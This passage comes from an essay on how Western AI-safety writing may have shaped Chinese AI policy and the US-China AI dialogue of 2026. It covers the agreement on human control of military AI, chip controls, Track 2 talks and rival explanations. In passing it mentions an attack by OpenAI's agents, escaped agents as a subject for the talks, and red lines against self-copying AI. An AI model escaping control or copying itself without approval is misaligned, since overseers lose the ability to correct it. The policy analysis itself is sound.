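The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general call by Xi for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Three days before the meeting,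 Washington had tightened its chip controls again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the agreement and the new controls, and says the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The governments had also scheduled another session of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing such obligations would go beyond Bessent's exchange of testing methods.

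The results so far look much more like Xiao Qian's list than like any of the strategy texts. In May Xiao proposed both a channel for incidents and exchanges on testing. The governments agreed to the channel in September, and by November Bessent was planning the exchanges. Xiao also gave a good reason for a channel, since one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But many people had suggested a hotline, and American officials may have proposed this one. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he had very low expectations of a hotline and preferred technical talks on testing.

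The term "super intelligence" in the diplomatic record could mislead a researcher looking for traces of the strategy texts. The White House says that the presidents agreed in September to speak of "super intelligence", but the Trump administration uses the term to mean AI. In Xinhua's November report, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence". Neither choice of words shows that anyone present was thinking about AI far beyond human ability.

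### Other explanations

New capabilities are the strongest rival explanation. Gewirtz thinks Mythos changed minds in Washington, where officials had mocked AI safety a few months earlier. Sheehan calls it "the bomb that scrambles this equation" for China as well, though he had heard conflicting reports about how worried Chinese officials were. Some of them apparently saw Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem. China also has its own evidence, such as Concordia's finding in August 2026 that the risk scores in its tests of advanced models had risen severalfold.

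An essay can also look more influential than it was when its author and policymakers are reacting to the same AI capabilities. Amodei's September essay cited the attack by OpenAI's agents, and nine days later Sing Tao reported that escaped agents were a subject for the government talks. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts could have taken the subject from the attack itself rather than from the essay.

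Chinese policy may also depend on how leaders see the country's own position. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that it moves between control and growth as leaders reassess China's technology and economy. If so, the new interest in safety could reflect confidence after DeepSeek's success. Sheehan also sees a pattern from the early internet, when Beijing first controlled what people could say, then used the technology to boost the economy, and only later dealt with its wider effects. If AI policy is following that pattern, it would be reaching the third phase at about the expected time.

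Domestic incidents explain some Chinese rules well, such as the protections for delivery riders. In April 2026 regulators finished a rule on human-like AI that deals with addiction and harm to children. Domestic incidents explain the concern about losing control of AI less well. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies cover illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks in detail but barely address frontier risks. If a Chinese laboratory had suffered a frightening loss of control, the guidelines would probably include instructions for responding to one.

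Track 2 meetings, where experts talk without official authority, are a more promising channel. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In March 2024, three months before *Situational Awareness* came out, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Scott Singer, Sheehan's co-author, also organises such talks. Participants usually promise not to quote each other, so the talks' influence is hard to document.

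The most direct visible route from Western thinking on AI safety to Chinese rules is through scientists. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads a working group on technical standards for AI safety. In July 2026, Zhou, Xue Lan and Bengio spoke at Concordia's forum in Shanghai, where the subjects included self-improving AI. The forum was a public event, not a Track 2 meeting, and speaking at the same event doesn't prove influence. But it put a leading Western advocate of caution in front of people who help write Chinese standards, and no Western strategy text is known to have reached them.

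Trade bargaining clearly shaped the form of the government talks, since the first session was part of trade negotiations and Bessent, a finance minister, was the main American voice. China may have agreed to discuss AI partly to keep tariffs low. But if it mainly wanted looser chip controls, the new restrictions of 16 November gave it a reason to cancel, and Xi still called for cooperation three days later. He may have cared more about the tariff truce than the chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy.

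China also had diplomatic reasons to talk. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, a foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that talks with Washington would help build "strategic stability". China had just founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to appeal to developing countries. A government that presents itself as a responsible great power gains from discussing AI safety even if it expects little to come of it. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

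In May, Sheehan also believed that the Americans were pushing the subject harder than the Chinese. The strategy texts could therefore influence Beijing indirectly, by changing American policy to which Beijing then has to respond, even if no official there has read them. JD Vance was already vice-president when he read *AI 2027*, and his administration later agreed to the talks. But Gewirtz names Vance among the officials who had mocked AI safety, and attributes the change to Mythos.

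### What can't be attributed

The dates rule out a few claims of influence. Xi didn't get the phrase about human control from any of the strategy texts, and *AI 2027* didn't introduce the CAC's experts to the idea that AI might seize power. Most other claims remain possible but unproven. Anthropic's June report may have helped make the end of Xi's speech more urgent, but so may a briefing by Chinese scientists, a speechwriter's own reading of the news, or Mythos.

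It is just as hard to say why Beijing hasn't taken up the texts' main proposals. China has not publicly offered to slow its AI development or to discuss thresholds for sabotage. Its officials may have studied and rejected these ideas, or never considered them. Washington isn't offering to do either, so Beijing has had no need to reply. Confidential reports to the leadership might show which explanation is right, but foreigners can't see them.

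The drafting of the safety framework is the easiest part to investigate further. Sheehan has already asked people involved in version 2.0 what they thought about AI safety. He or someone else could ask which foreign texts they consulted when they wrote about loss of control. They might be reluctant to name an American company that state media have since attacked, but they would have less reason to hide their use of an article by Bengio.
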